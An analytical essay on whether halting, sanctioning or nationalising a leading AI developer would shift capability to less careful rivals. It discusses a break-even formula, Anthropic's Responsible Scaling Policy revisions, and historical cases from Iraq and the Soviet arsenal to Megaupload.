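# Does Sanctioning or Halting a Leading AI Developer Shift Capability to Less Careful Ones?

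## What is the argument that stopping a leading AI developer empowers worse ones?

The power-vacuum argument is that removing or weakening a dominant actor lets a worse one take its place. It began as an argument about states, in which a government collapses and warlords or a harsher regime replace it. Since at least 2023, people have also used it against proposals to stop, punish or take over the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence.

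Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leading developers are the few with the most capable models at a given time, and their order changes often. If one of them stops, its customers will still want AI, its researchers will still want jobs and its investors will still have money, so competitors may take over much of its work. If those competitors take fewer precautions, the world could end up in more danger than if nobody had intervened.

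### The measures, and what "less careful" means

A *sanction* is a government penalty that cuts a developer off from customers, suppliers, money or markets without ordering it to stop. For example, a government could ban its agencies from buying the developer's models.

A *halt* is a stop to training, internal use or release, and either a government or the developer itself can decide on it. Both happened in 2026. US export controls put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In November Anthropic chose a halt of its own: as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it put off the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.)

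*Nationalisation* means that a government takes ownership or operational control of a developer. The work may then continue under new management, in which case rivals gain only the staff, customers and investors who leave.

A rival may be "less careful" in either of two senses. It may take weaker precautions against accidents, loss of control, theft and misuse, or it may set fewer limits on use, letting customers do things the halted developer forbids, such as certain kinds of military or surveillance work. A company that forbids many uses might still guard its models badly, so it is clearer to use "careful" only for precautions and to name limits on use separately. A government that sanctions a developer over its limits on use will push customers towards rivals with fewer limits, whose precautions could be better or worse.

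### The premises and the break-even test

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A sanction, halt or nationalisation stops or weakens the leading developer.
2. Rivals take over its activity.
3. Those rivals are less careful.
4. The harm from the rivals' extra activity exceeds the harm that the measure avoids.

The comparison of harms does not follow from the claims about rivals. Rivals could take over some of the activity and be somewhat less careful with it, and the halt could still remove most of the danger. The result depends on how much activity they take over and how much less careful they are, as a little algebra shows.

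Write *H* for the harm that the leading developer's activity risks over, say, a year. A complete halt removes *H*. Rivals then take over a fraction *r* of that activity, the **replacement share**, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each unit of activity risks *d* times as much harm in their hands as it did in the halted developer's; *d* is the **danger ratio**. The rivals' extra activity adds *r* × *d* × *H*, so:

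net change in harm = *H* × (*r* × *d* − 1)

A halt reduces harm only if replacement share times danger ratio is below 1.

Take rivals who are twice as dangerous, and let the leading developer's activity risk 100 units of harm. If rivals take over half of it, they add 50 × 2 = 100 units, and the halt has achieved nothing. That is the break-even point. If they take over 30%, they add 60 units and total harm falls by 40. If they take over 80%, they add 160 and it rises by 60. The same arithmetic for other danger ratios:

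| Danger ratio | Break-even replacement share | Net change in harm if rivals take over half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −50% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | none |
| 4 | 0.25 | +100% |
| 10 | 0.10 | +400% |

If rivals are only as dangerous as the halted developer (a danger ratio of 1), no replacement share can make a halt harmful, and at worst it changes nothing. So anyone who makes the power-vacuum argument has to show that rivals are more dangerous, not just that they exist and are eager. Someone who thinks rivals are ten times as dangerous should worry about a halt even if only a small share of the activity moves to them.

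The danger ratio depends on capability as well as carelessness. A rival with poor safeguards but a much weaker model may risk less harm per unit of activity than the developer it replaces, at least until its models catch up.

### What falls outside the test

The formula treats harm as proportional to activity. This assumption is acceptable for misuse by customers, since more use means more chances of misuse. It fits loss of control less well, since one badly trained model at one company might be enough to cause it.

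The argument also ignores timing. Rivals need time to replace a halted developer, and delaying harm by two years helps if someone uses that time to prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. But if chips keep improving while training is paused, capability could jump suddenly when the halt ends.

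Halting a developer could also reduce safety research. The developer may no longer study the most capable models, and other companies may lose findings they would have copied. The size of the loss depends on the kind of halt. A company that loses its revenue to a sanction will probably cut research, while one that pauses by choice can increase it. Scripps News reported that Anthropic was using its six-week delay to move technical staff onto safety, security and alignment.

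Political effects are the hardest to quantify. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its own product is dangerous makes its warning more credible, and legislators might respond by imposing a limit on every frontier developer. They might also do nothing, and investors might move their money to companies that are still training models. A halt that fails the break-even test could still be worthwhile if it leads to a common limit, and one that passes could still be a mistake if legislators do nothing and investment shifts to other developers.

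### The argument in use

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave an early and full version of this argument in a 2023 essay against a pause in AI development. Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries, and predicted that it would push capability research underground and into countries with looser rules. Illegal laboratories would form inside the pausing countries and rent training hardware abroad to avoid detection. The least safety-conscious researchers would join companies based elsewhere, and remote work would let them do so without moving. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment to get ahead while they could.

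Those predictions bear on both quantities in the test. The departure of the least cautious researchers is a reason to expect a high danger ratio. But Belrose also assumed that progress outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace", which implies a replacement share below 1, since rivals would not make up the whole loss. Whether the product of the two exceeds 1 then depends on how much laxer the other countries are, which the essay does not estimate. Belrose also objected that a pause would deprive alignment research of capable models to study and would end in a dangerous jump in capability, but neither objection requires any activity to move to rivals. Another participant in the same debate objected that pause advocates wanted a temporary measure on the way to international rules, not a lasting halt by a few countries. Belrose answered that international backing was unlikely,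 so the partial pause was the one to judge.

By 2026 the argument had moved from essays into company policy and government thinking. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that US developers and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. Amodei wrote in September that declining to build the technology may simply place "AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. This worry is more about a developer's purpose than its precautions. An authoritarian state might guard its models well and still use them to do harm, so the danger ratio has to include deliberate harm.

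Anthropic has used both a weak and a strong form of the argument, sometimes in the same document. In the weak form, a new leader replaces the old one and little improves, which in the terms of the test is a product close to 1. In the strong form, a halt makes matters worse, which would require a product above 1. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, on AI systems that help to develop their successors. It used the weak form when it wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. According to Dawn, Anthropic also warned in the post that unilateral or poorly coordinated slowdowns could backfire if less cautious actors kept advancing, which is the strong form. A writer for Lawfare accepted the weak form, agreeing that a single company's pause "would accomplish little", but still thought that frontier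 developers together might have a duty to stop and investigate. The weak form is a reason to want a common rule, but not a reason to fear a halt.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's published policy on which precautions its models require. The power-vacuum argument began as a footnote in the policy and later became the main reason for a rewrite.

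In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the precautions each would require, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those precautions in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. From the start, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. In version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception considerably, so that it could lower its precautions if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

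On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) and dropped its commitment to pause. The policy's introduction, cited here from version 3.4, which took effect in July, gives the reasoning. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to implement safety measures while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The passage is therefore a forecast, and it includes no estimate of how much activity would move to other developers or how much worse those developers are.

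Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two lists. The first covers what it will do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model used to be a commitment for future models and is now a recommendation. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy. Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point, from strict precautions it could relax if competitors were lax to looser ones it tightens if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

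Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
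- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The break-even test favours a halt in exactly these cases. If no competitor is near, the replacement share is close to 0, at least for a while, and if every competitor is better protected than Anthropic, the danger ratio is below 1. Anthropic made no commitment for the case in between, where a less careful rival is close behind, and that looks like the usual one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic (2026) spelled out in version 3.1 that it can still pause when nothing obliges it to.

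If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose much of that risk anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and precautions with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. These rules at least require Anthropic to produce evidence about how dangerous its systems are compared with its competitors', rather than assume it.

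### The defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He defended the rewrite on the day of its release. He wrote that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years except a pause, perhaps for years, or something equally drastic. He also thought that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement by giving staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had would bring enormous burdens.

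Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause rests on a guess that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each is tempted to cheat. He expected that in the politics of early 2026, a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thought a pause might be right under other political conditions or with more persuasive evidence of danger, but he doubted that anyone could write those conditions down in advance. This is an informed insider's judgement, but he named neither the companies nor his evidence about them.

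Williams and Freund were at first hostile to Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but they mostly came to accept it. They agree that the collective-action problem is real and think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind; keep it and invoke the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the added risk; or drop it and say why, which they prefer. They had never thought a pause likely. Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny that a worrying Risk Report will not. Other companies may also treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

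Other critics were angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Several people recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. One response was that a promise you can rewrite at will isn't much of a promise. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich from a stock-market listing. The company listed in November 2026, and Scripps News put its value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading. These criticisms are a reason to want evidence for the power-vacuum argument from someone other than the company that profits by carrying on, though they don't show that the argument is wrong.

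One criticism is that the danger ratio can change, because how careful a company is depends on what it does. If a developer drops precautions to keep up with a careless rival, the ratio between them shrinks towards 1, and halting the developer would avoid more harm. The more precautions it drops to stay ahead, the weaker its claim that the world needs it there, and if every developer makes that claim, none of them stops.

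## What followed when governments collapsed or rulers were removed?

People have long feared power vacuums in government, and Anthropic's fear that the least careful developers would set the pace applies the same idea to companies. The metaphor comes from Aristotle's followers, who held that empty space cannot exist in nature because the surrounding matter rushes in. Political scientists use it more cautiously. Kassab, in *Power Vacuums and Global Politics*, defines a power vacuum as a territory without legitimate state authority, which opportunistic states, criminals and terrorist networks may try to control. Graefrath (2023), in *Power Vacuums in Great Power Politics*, applies the term to collapses of international authority, as when a great power withdraws or collapses, and asks why other great powers compete for some of these places and not others. Neither definition implies that whoever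 fills the vacuum will be worse than the old authority, or that anyone will fill it.

In the usual account, a worse successor emerges in four steps. First, the government loses its authority, so nobody enforces rules or settles disputes. Second, soldiers, police and officials lose their posts but keep their skills, and now have a grievance. Third, their weapons are left for whoever reaches them first. Fourth, the best-organised group takes over. This last step makes the successor likely to be worse, because the groups that hold together in a lawless place tend to be secret policemen, prison gangs and militias, and they win by being disciplined and ruthless. If the successor to a bad government were chosen at random, it might well be an improvement.

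### Iraq: the two orders

Iraq is the usual example. In May 2003, a few weeks after a US-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, the American diplomat Paul Bremer arrived to run the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority. Within eleven days he signed two orders that dismantled much of the Iraqi state.

Order 1, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), removed everyone in four senior ranks of Saddam's Baath party from public jobs and banned them from future ones. It also removed all full party members, whatever their rank, from the top three layers of management at ministries, universities and hospitals. In ADST's *De-Baathification and Dismantling the Iraqi Army* (2016), an official recalled that the Pentagon had modelled the policy on the removal of Nazis in occupied Germany, "but much milder", and expected it to affect some 20,000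 people. Pfiffner's *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010) puts the real figure at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party to keep their jobs. US commanders had thought the purge would cover only the top two ranks, perhaps 6,000 people. The health ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officials.

Bremer dissolved Iraq's defence ministry, armed forces and intelligence services, along with several paramilitary groups, under the Coalition Provisional Authority's Order 2, *Dissolution of Entities* (2003). Pfiffner counts 385,000 people in the armed forces and another 50,000 in presidential security units. He also includes 285,000 interior ministry staff, which looks like an error because the order doesn't list that ministry. Bremer wrote in a memo of 19 May that he was keeping it because its police were helping to maintain order.

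The terms of dismissal were harshest for the people with the most military skill. Ordinary employees were due a single payment of about a month's wages. Officers ranked colonel or above would get no payment or pension unless they could prove they had not been senior party members. Lower-ranking soldiers could apply to join a new army, but Bremer warned in his memo that it would have few places, especially for officers. After former soldiers protested that summer, the occupation authority agreed to pay many of them monthly stipends.

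Several people predicted trouble from these orders at the time. Bremer himself recommended keeping most military pensions because cutting them off might lead to serious discontent, more terrorism and much more crime. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad told him that Order 1 would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground by nightfall, and that he would regret it within six months. In late May, according to a Guardian report cited by Talking Points Memo, a senior UN relief official warned that demobilising 400,000 soldiers without finding them work could start a "low-intensity conflict".

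Pfiffner thinks the two orders strengthened the insurgency in four ways. They left hundreds of thousands of people unable to support their families, broke the services people depended on for normal life, left too few forces to keep the peace, and turned armed, trained men against the occupation. Only the last involves anyone moving to a rival organisation. The other three would have hurt Iraq even if no insurgent group had hired any officers.

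Bremer's defence is that there was no army left to disband. He told Lopez in a National Review interview that not one unit was intact when Baghdad fell, and that the Shia conscripts had gone home and would not return to an army they hated. The British Iraq Inquiry recorded that on 16 May some Iraqi politicians asked Bremer to extend the purge to the army and security services, so keeping Saddam's officers might have provoked a different revolt. Pfiffner replies that the soldiers went home because American leaflets had told them not to fight and promised them places in a post-war army. By mid-May 137,000 had registered to return, and intelligence estimates suggested that most of the army could have been back within two weeks.

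Scholars still dispute how much of the disaster came from the orders. Hendrickson and Tucker, in a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, accept many criticisms of the planning but argue that the invasion itself made disorder and insurgency close to inevitable. Byman (2016), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, thinks Iraq's divisions would have made any occupation hard, but that sending too few troops, disbanding the army and purging too many Baathists made matters much worse. The evidence fits Byman's view best, since the warnings came early but the country was already in chaos when Bremer landed.

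### Did Saddam's officers build the Islamic State?

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized Mosul and much of northern and western Iraq in 2014, is the standard example of a worse successor. *IS top command dominated by ex-officers in Saddam's army*, an Associated Press report published by Dawn in 2015, cited Iraqi officials who estimated that 100 to 160 veterans of Saddam's forces held posts in the group, mostly at middle and senior levels. An intelligence chief said that these veterans governed seven of the group's 12 Iraqi provinces and held at least four seats on its military council, which had seven to nine members. PISM's *The Role of Iraq's Former Regime Elements in Islamic State* found that at least seven of 17 identified leaders might have come from the old regime, or 14 if unverified claims are true. All these figures are based on intelligence about men who used several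 false names, and Iraqi officials admitted that they often did not know who had replaced whom.

The career of Samir al-Khlifawi, known as Haji Bakr, fits the four steps very closely. He was a colonel in the intelligence service of Saddam's air defence force. In Der Spiegel's *The Terror Strategist*, an Iraqi journalist who knew of him says the dissolution of the army left him "bitter and unemployed". He went underground, joined the jihadist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and spent 2006 to 2008 in American-run prisons, where he and other former officers built a network. In 2010 they installed the cleric Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as the group's leader. Haji Bakr later drew up 31 pages of plans for taking over Syrian towns, in which agents would open a missionary office, recruit informers and list the powerful families and their secrets. Der Spiegel interpreted the plans as an adaptation of Saddam's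 own system of surveillance. After Haji Bakr died in January 2014, other former Iraqi officers succeeded him as head of the military council, according to the George Washington University Program on Extremism's *The Islamic State's Department of Soldiers*.

But the link is weaker than it first appears. Saddam's army was so large that a Sunni insurgent group in Iraq would have contained some of his soldiers whatever Bremer had done. Orton (2015), in *A Response to Criticism*, quotes this objection from the journalist Seth Frantzman and disputes it, arguing that Frantzman underestimates the officers' impact and gets the timing of their move wrong. Even on the highest estimate, only 160 veterans of an army of 385,000, about one in 2,400, joined the group's leadership. Ronen Zeidel's study of more than 600 commanders, which Orton (2017) summarises in *One More Time on Saddam and the Islamic State*,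 found that they were overwhelmingly Iraqi Sunni Arabs. That makes the group a local product, though the study doesn't show how many of the commanders had lost jobs in 2003.

Some officers had also been militants before they lost their posts. The intelligence chief told the Associated Press that most of those in the Islamic State had shown signs of religious militancy under Saddam, who began to tolerate Islamists in the army during a "Faith Campaign" in the 1990s. One major was loading weapons onto trucks as American troops approached Baghdad, and he took them to Zarqawi's group. Order 2 came weeks later, so it can't have been his reason for leaving.

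In *A Pedigree of Terror*, Whiteside (2017) goes further and calls Baathist influence a myth. Using captured documents and the group's statements since 2003, he finds that veterans of the wider jihadist movement controlled its politics, money, religion and media and decided whom to admit. Former regime members became prominent only after 2010. Both accounts can be partly true, because a few skilled officers could have made an existing movement much better at war and espionage without choosing its aims. If so, dissolving the army may have given the worse successor expertise that it could not easily have produced itself, but did not create that successor.

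Even then, the Islamic State took over only part of what Saddam had held. Most of the Iraqi state passed to elected governments led by Shia parties, the Kurds ran their own region, and the Islamic State had lost all its Iraqi cities by the end of 2017. Saddam had killed tens of thousands of Kurds, so a fair comparison would weigh the later violence against what he might have done if he had stayed in power, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

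### Libya after 2011

A power vacuum can also form without an occupier's decree, as it did in Libya. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, who had kept the regular army weak and relied on units commanded by relatives and loyalists. No foreign force stayed to keep order. The militias that had fought him kept their weapons. The interim government put them on the public payroll without gaining control over them, and the pay gave young men a reason to join militias. In 2013, under pressure from armed groups, parliament barred many Gaddafi-era officials from public office. Civil war resumed in 2014, and the Islamic State held the city of Sirte from 2015 to 2016.

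Weapons and fighters also crossed borders. Tuareg soldiers who had served Gaddafi returned to Mali with arms from Libya and helped start a rebellion there in January 2012, and jihadist groups then took over much of the north. Libya's collapse was only part of the cause, since Mali's own government was weak and its army mutinied that March. Still, this is a clear case of dangerous capability moving to people outside the country whose government fell.

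### Germany and Japan after 1945

Dissolving an army does not always cause an insurgency. After the Second World War, the Allies abolished the armed forces of Germany and Japan, which had millions of men under arms. Nazi plans for guerrilla resistance came to very little, and Japan had no significant armed underground. None of the successor governments was worse than the regime it replaced, even in eastern Germany, where the Soviet Union installed a dictatorship.

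In Germany the Allies left almost no power vacuum. About 1.6 million American soldiers were in the country when it surrendered, alongside large British, French and Soviet armies, and the Allies held much of the defeated army as prisoners. The purge of Nazis was broad at first but did not last. West Germany restored the rights of most dismissed civil servants in 1951, and former officers helped to build its new army from 1955. This leniency let many people escape punishment they deserved, but it also gave skilled people more to gain from the new state than from fighting it.

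Japan is more informative because it had fewer occupying troops per resident. About 350,000 American troops supervised about 72 million people at the end of 1945, or roughly 5 per 1,000, compared with about 6 per 1,000 in Iraq in 2003. So the number of soldiers can't explain the whole difference in outcome. In Japan, the emperor told his forces to surrender, and the army and navy ministries became demobilisation ministries that sent their own men home. The occupation authorities purged about 200,000 people, most of them military officers, but kept the civil service working. In Iraq, Bremer removed both managers and soldiers after looters had wrecked many ministries.

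### The Soviet nuclear arsenal

The Soviet collapse in 1991 is perhaps the best comparison for a dangerous technology that depends on rare expertise. The country had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads, spread over several republics that were becoming independent. Its weapons scientists often went unpaid, and Iran and North Korea had good reason to hire them. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The same year an engineer stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a laboratory at Podolsk before the police caught him.

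Yet no Soviet warhead is confirmed to have reached another state or a terrorist group. The Soviet military command passed largely intact to Russia and kept custody of the weapons. All the battlefield warheads were back in Russia by mid-1992, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent back the long-range ones by the end of 1996. From late 1991 the United States paid for secure transport, storage and dismantling under the Nunn-Lugar programme. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan.

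Other programmes tried to keep weapons expertise from spreading. The International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union set up in Moscow, paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists for civilian research. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and found that about 20% would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing. But respondents may not act as they say they would, and scientists who win grants may differ in other ways from those who don't. The center also began work only in 1994, after some of the most chaotic years, so unbroken Russian custody probably deserves much of the credit. Still, grants are at least a tested way to keep specialists from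 selling their skills, and they are cheap by the standards of nuclear policy.

### What studies of many cases found

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 cases in which foreign powers imposed a change of regime during the twentieth century, and tried to correct for the fact that interveners do not choose their targets at random. On average, overthrowing a government did little to make a country democratic. Even holding elections was not enough unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan met most of these conditions, and Iraq met few. However, the study measures democracy, and a country can stay undemocratic without getting a worse ruler, so it is stronger evidence against expecting improvement than for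 expecting something worse.

Research on armed groups is more divided. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan studied 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which governments killed or captured group leaders. She found that groups that lost their leaders collapsed less often than groups whose leaders were not targeted, and that targeting leaders was especially likely to backfire when the group was large, old, religious or separatist.

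Two studies from 2012 reached more favourable results. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* compared the successes and failures among 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders in about 90 campaigns. After a success, governments were more likely to win, wars were more likely to end soon and insurgents carried out fewer attacks. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was about eight times as likely to end as one that did not. The effect halved within a group's first ten years and had nearly vanished after twenty.

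Jordan, Price and Johnston disagree largely because they made different comparisons. Governments target the leaders of groups they expect to be dangerous and durable, so the groups Jordan used as a baseline might have collapsed sooner anyway. Johnston's design deals with this better, since luck often decides whether a bomb or a raid reaches its target. They also measured different outcomes. Jordan looked for collapse within a short period, Price for the end of a group at any time, and Johnston for success in a war. Price and Johnston have the stronger case that removing a leader can weaken the group itself. Jordan and Price agree that older organisations survive the loss of a leader better, presumably because they have deputies, routines and records that don't depend on one person.

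None of the three covers whether another group then takes over. Studies of Mexican drug trafficking do, and their results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to remove a dominant actor. From 2006 the Mexican government tried to kill or capture the heads of trafficking organisations. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), compared places where this happened with similar places where it did not. Drug-related killings rose, mostly in the first six months, and homicides among the general population rose for longer. Removing lieutenants increased violence mainly in towns on transport routes.

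*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Melissa Dell, 2015) compares towns where the PAN, the party behind the crackdown on drug trafficking, barely won the mayor's office with towns where it barely lost. These towns should otherwise be similar, but PAN mayors were more likely to act against traffickers. The chance of a drug-related killing in a given month was about 8 percentage points higher after a narrow PAN victory than after a narrow loss. Rival traffickers seem to have been fighting to seize territory from groups the crackdown had weakened. Dell also modelled the cheapest trafficking routes to the US border and found that a crackdown in one town diverted drugs, and some violence, to towns on alternative routes.

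This case closely resembles the kind of replacement considered in the break-even test. The crackdown weakened the trafficker who controlled a town, but American customers still wanted drugs and other traffickers could supply them. The extra violence came mostly from competition to replace him, rather than from the new trafficker being crueller. If replacement is orderly, that part of the harm may not occur.

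### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Who held authority afterwards | What became of trained people | Did a worse holder gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Occupiers with a gutted civil service | Dismissed with little pay | Yes, in part of the country until 2017 |
| Libya | A weak interim government | Stayed in or joined militias | Yes, in places |
| Germany | Very large occupying armies | Imprisoned or screened, later mostly re-employed | No |
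| Japan | The existing civil service under American supervision | Sent home by their own ministries | No |
| Soviet nuclear arsenal | The inherited Russian command | Mostly kept their posts, some with foreign grants | No known case |

In the cases that turned out well, someone kept control of the weapons, and most of the skilled people had a tolerable future under the new order. These conditions mattered more than how completely the old institution disappeared. Panama supports this reading. After the United States removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989, the new government abolished the army but took many of its members into a new police force, and no insurgency followed.

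People also seldom mention Panama when they talk about power vacuums, which points to a bias in the usual evidence. Authoritarian governments fell quickly in Czechoslovakia and Portugal, but few people describe either as a vacuum, because democracies replaced them and people use the term for failures. Foreign powers also tend to intervene in places that are already unstable, so some of the disorder that follows would have happened anyway. The evidence can also be biased the other way, because governments avoid overthrowing regimes where they expect a catastrophe, especially those with nuclear weapons. The cases we can observe may therefore leave out the worst ones.

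A frontier developer shares some of these conditions, since its specialists and the demand for its product would outlast it, much as demand for drugs outlasts a trafficker's arrest. The Soviet experience suggests that a government halting a developer should care what the developer's researchers do next, and may find it worthwhile to pay them. The Iraqi orders suggest that dismissing everyone by rank is a bad way to halt a developer.

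When a government halts a company, courts and police keep working, and the company's rivals have to obey the law and can win its customers without force. Ruthlessness is therefore much less of an advantage than after a state collapses, though competition might still favour developers that spend less on precautions. A dismissed engineer in California usually has savings and several job offers, so poverty is unlikely to drive her to a worse employer, but those offers also make it easier for her to move to a rival.

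The theft of a trained model is harder to detect than the theft of a warhead. Guards can count warheads to see whether any are missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched. Keeping custody of a halted developer's models therefore means preventing every copy, including those that departing staff might make. Chips are easier to account for because they are physical objects in a few large buildings.

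The comparison with a collapsed state fits better when research moves abroad. A government can supervise rivals on its own territory, as the Allies supervised Germany, but it can't enforce anything in the countries where Belrose expected research to move if there were a pause.

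## What followed when the leading firm in a market was shut down or sanctioned?

Companies that closed or lost their suppliers resemble AI developers more closely than fallen governments do, and the data on them are better. Researchers have counted website visits, drug sales and audit contracts before and after a leading firm disappeared, which allows at least rough estimates of the replacement share.

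### File sharing

Napster, a program launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers for free. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's own servers held the index of who had what, which record companies could challenge in court. Napster went offline in July 2001, when several similar programs already existed. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded about 3 billion files through the four most popular ones that August, compared with about 2.8 billion through Napster in its busiest month. That suggests a replacement share close to 1 within weeks, although file sharing was growing fast and some of the August downloads would have happened even if Napster had stayed online.

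Napster's successors were harder to control. Kazaa and the programs that used the Gnutella network had no central index, so nobody could block a song by deleting it from one. Kazaa also came with software that tracked its users for advertisers. Film and record companies did not win a Supreme Court ruling against the makers of such programs until 2005. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, cite industry figures showing that recorded-music revenue halved in the decade after Napster's launch, though they warn that this doesn't prove piracy was the cause.

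The closure of Megaupload went better for copyright owners. Megaupload was a storage site where people shared links to pirated films, and it accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic when US authorities shut it down in January 2012. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Megaupload Shutdown Boosted Movie Revenues* (2013), that he and Smith wanted to test the argument that closing such sites is a game of whack-a-mole. They compared countries where Megaupload had been more and less popular. Nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited it or its sister site in the month before the closure, compared with under 2% of Americans. Digital film sales and rentals rose more in the countries that had used it more. Across 12 countries, Danaher and Smith estimated that the closure raised studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. So at least some users moved to legal services,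 but the study measures sales, not piracy, and doesn't show how many others moved to other pirate sites.

The result may have been better partly because the rivals were frightened. Within days of Megaupload's shutdown, two competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting people download files uploaded by others, and many other sites followed (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018, *Catch Me if You Can*). US prosecutors had charged Megaupload with a crime that its competitors were plausibly committing too, so the competitors cut back when they could have expanded.

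Cinemas did less well from the closure of Megaupload. *Piracy and box office movie revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) compared films that had been available on the site with films that hadn't. Only films that opened in many cinemas gained from the closure, and the average effect on revenue was negative, probably because people who watched smaller films illegally had recommended them to others.

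The best direct measurement of replacement comes from Germany, where police closed kino.to, a streaming site with 79% of the German market for pirated video, in June 2011. Aguiar and colleagues had complete web browsing records for 5,000 people in Germany and 15,000 in France, Italy and the UK. After the closure, kino.to's users cut their visits to piracy sites by about 27%. If at least 79% of their visits had gone to kino.to, they replaced between two-thirds and three-quarters of those visits with visits to other piracy sites. In that case, closing the site reduced harm unless a visit to one of its replacements was at least roughly one and a half times as harmful as a visit to kino.to. The average reduction across all the Germans in the sample was only 4.5%, presumably because most of them had never used the site.

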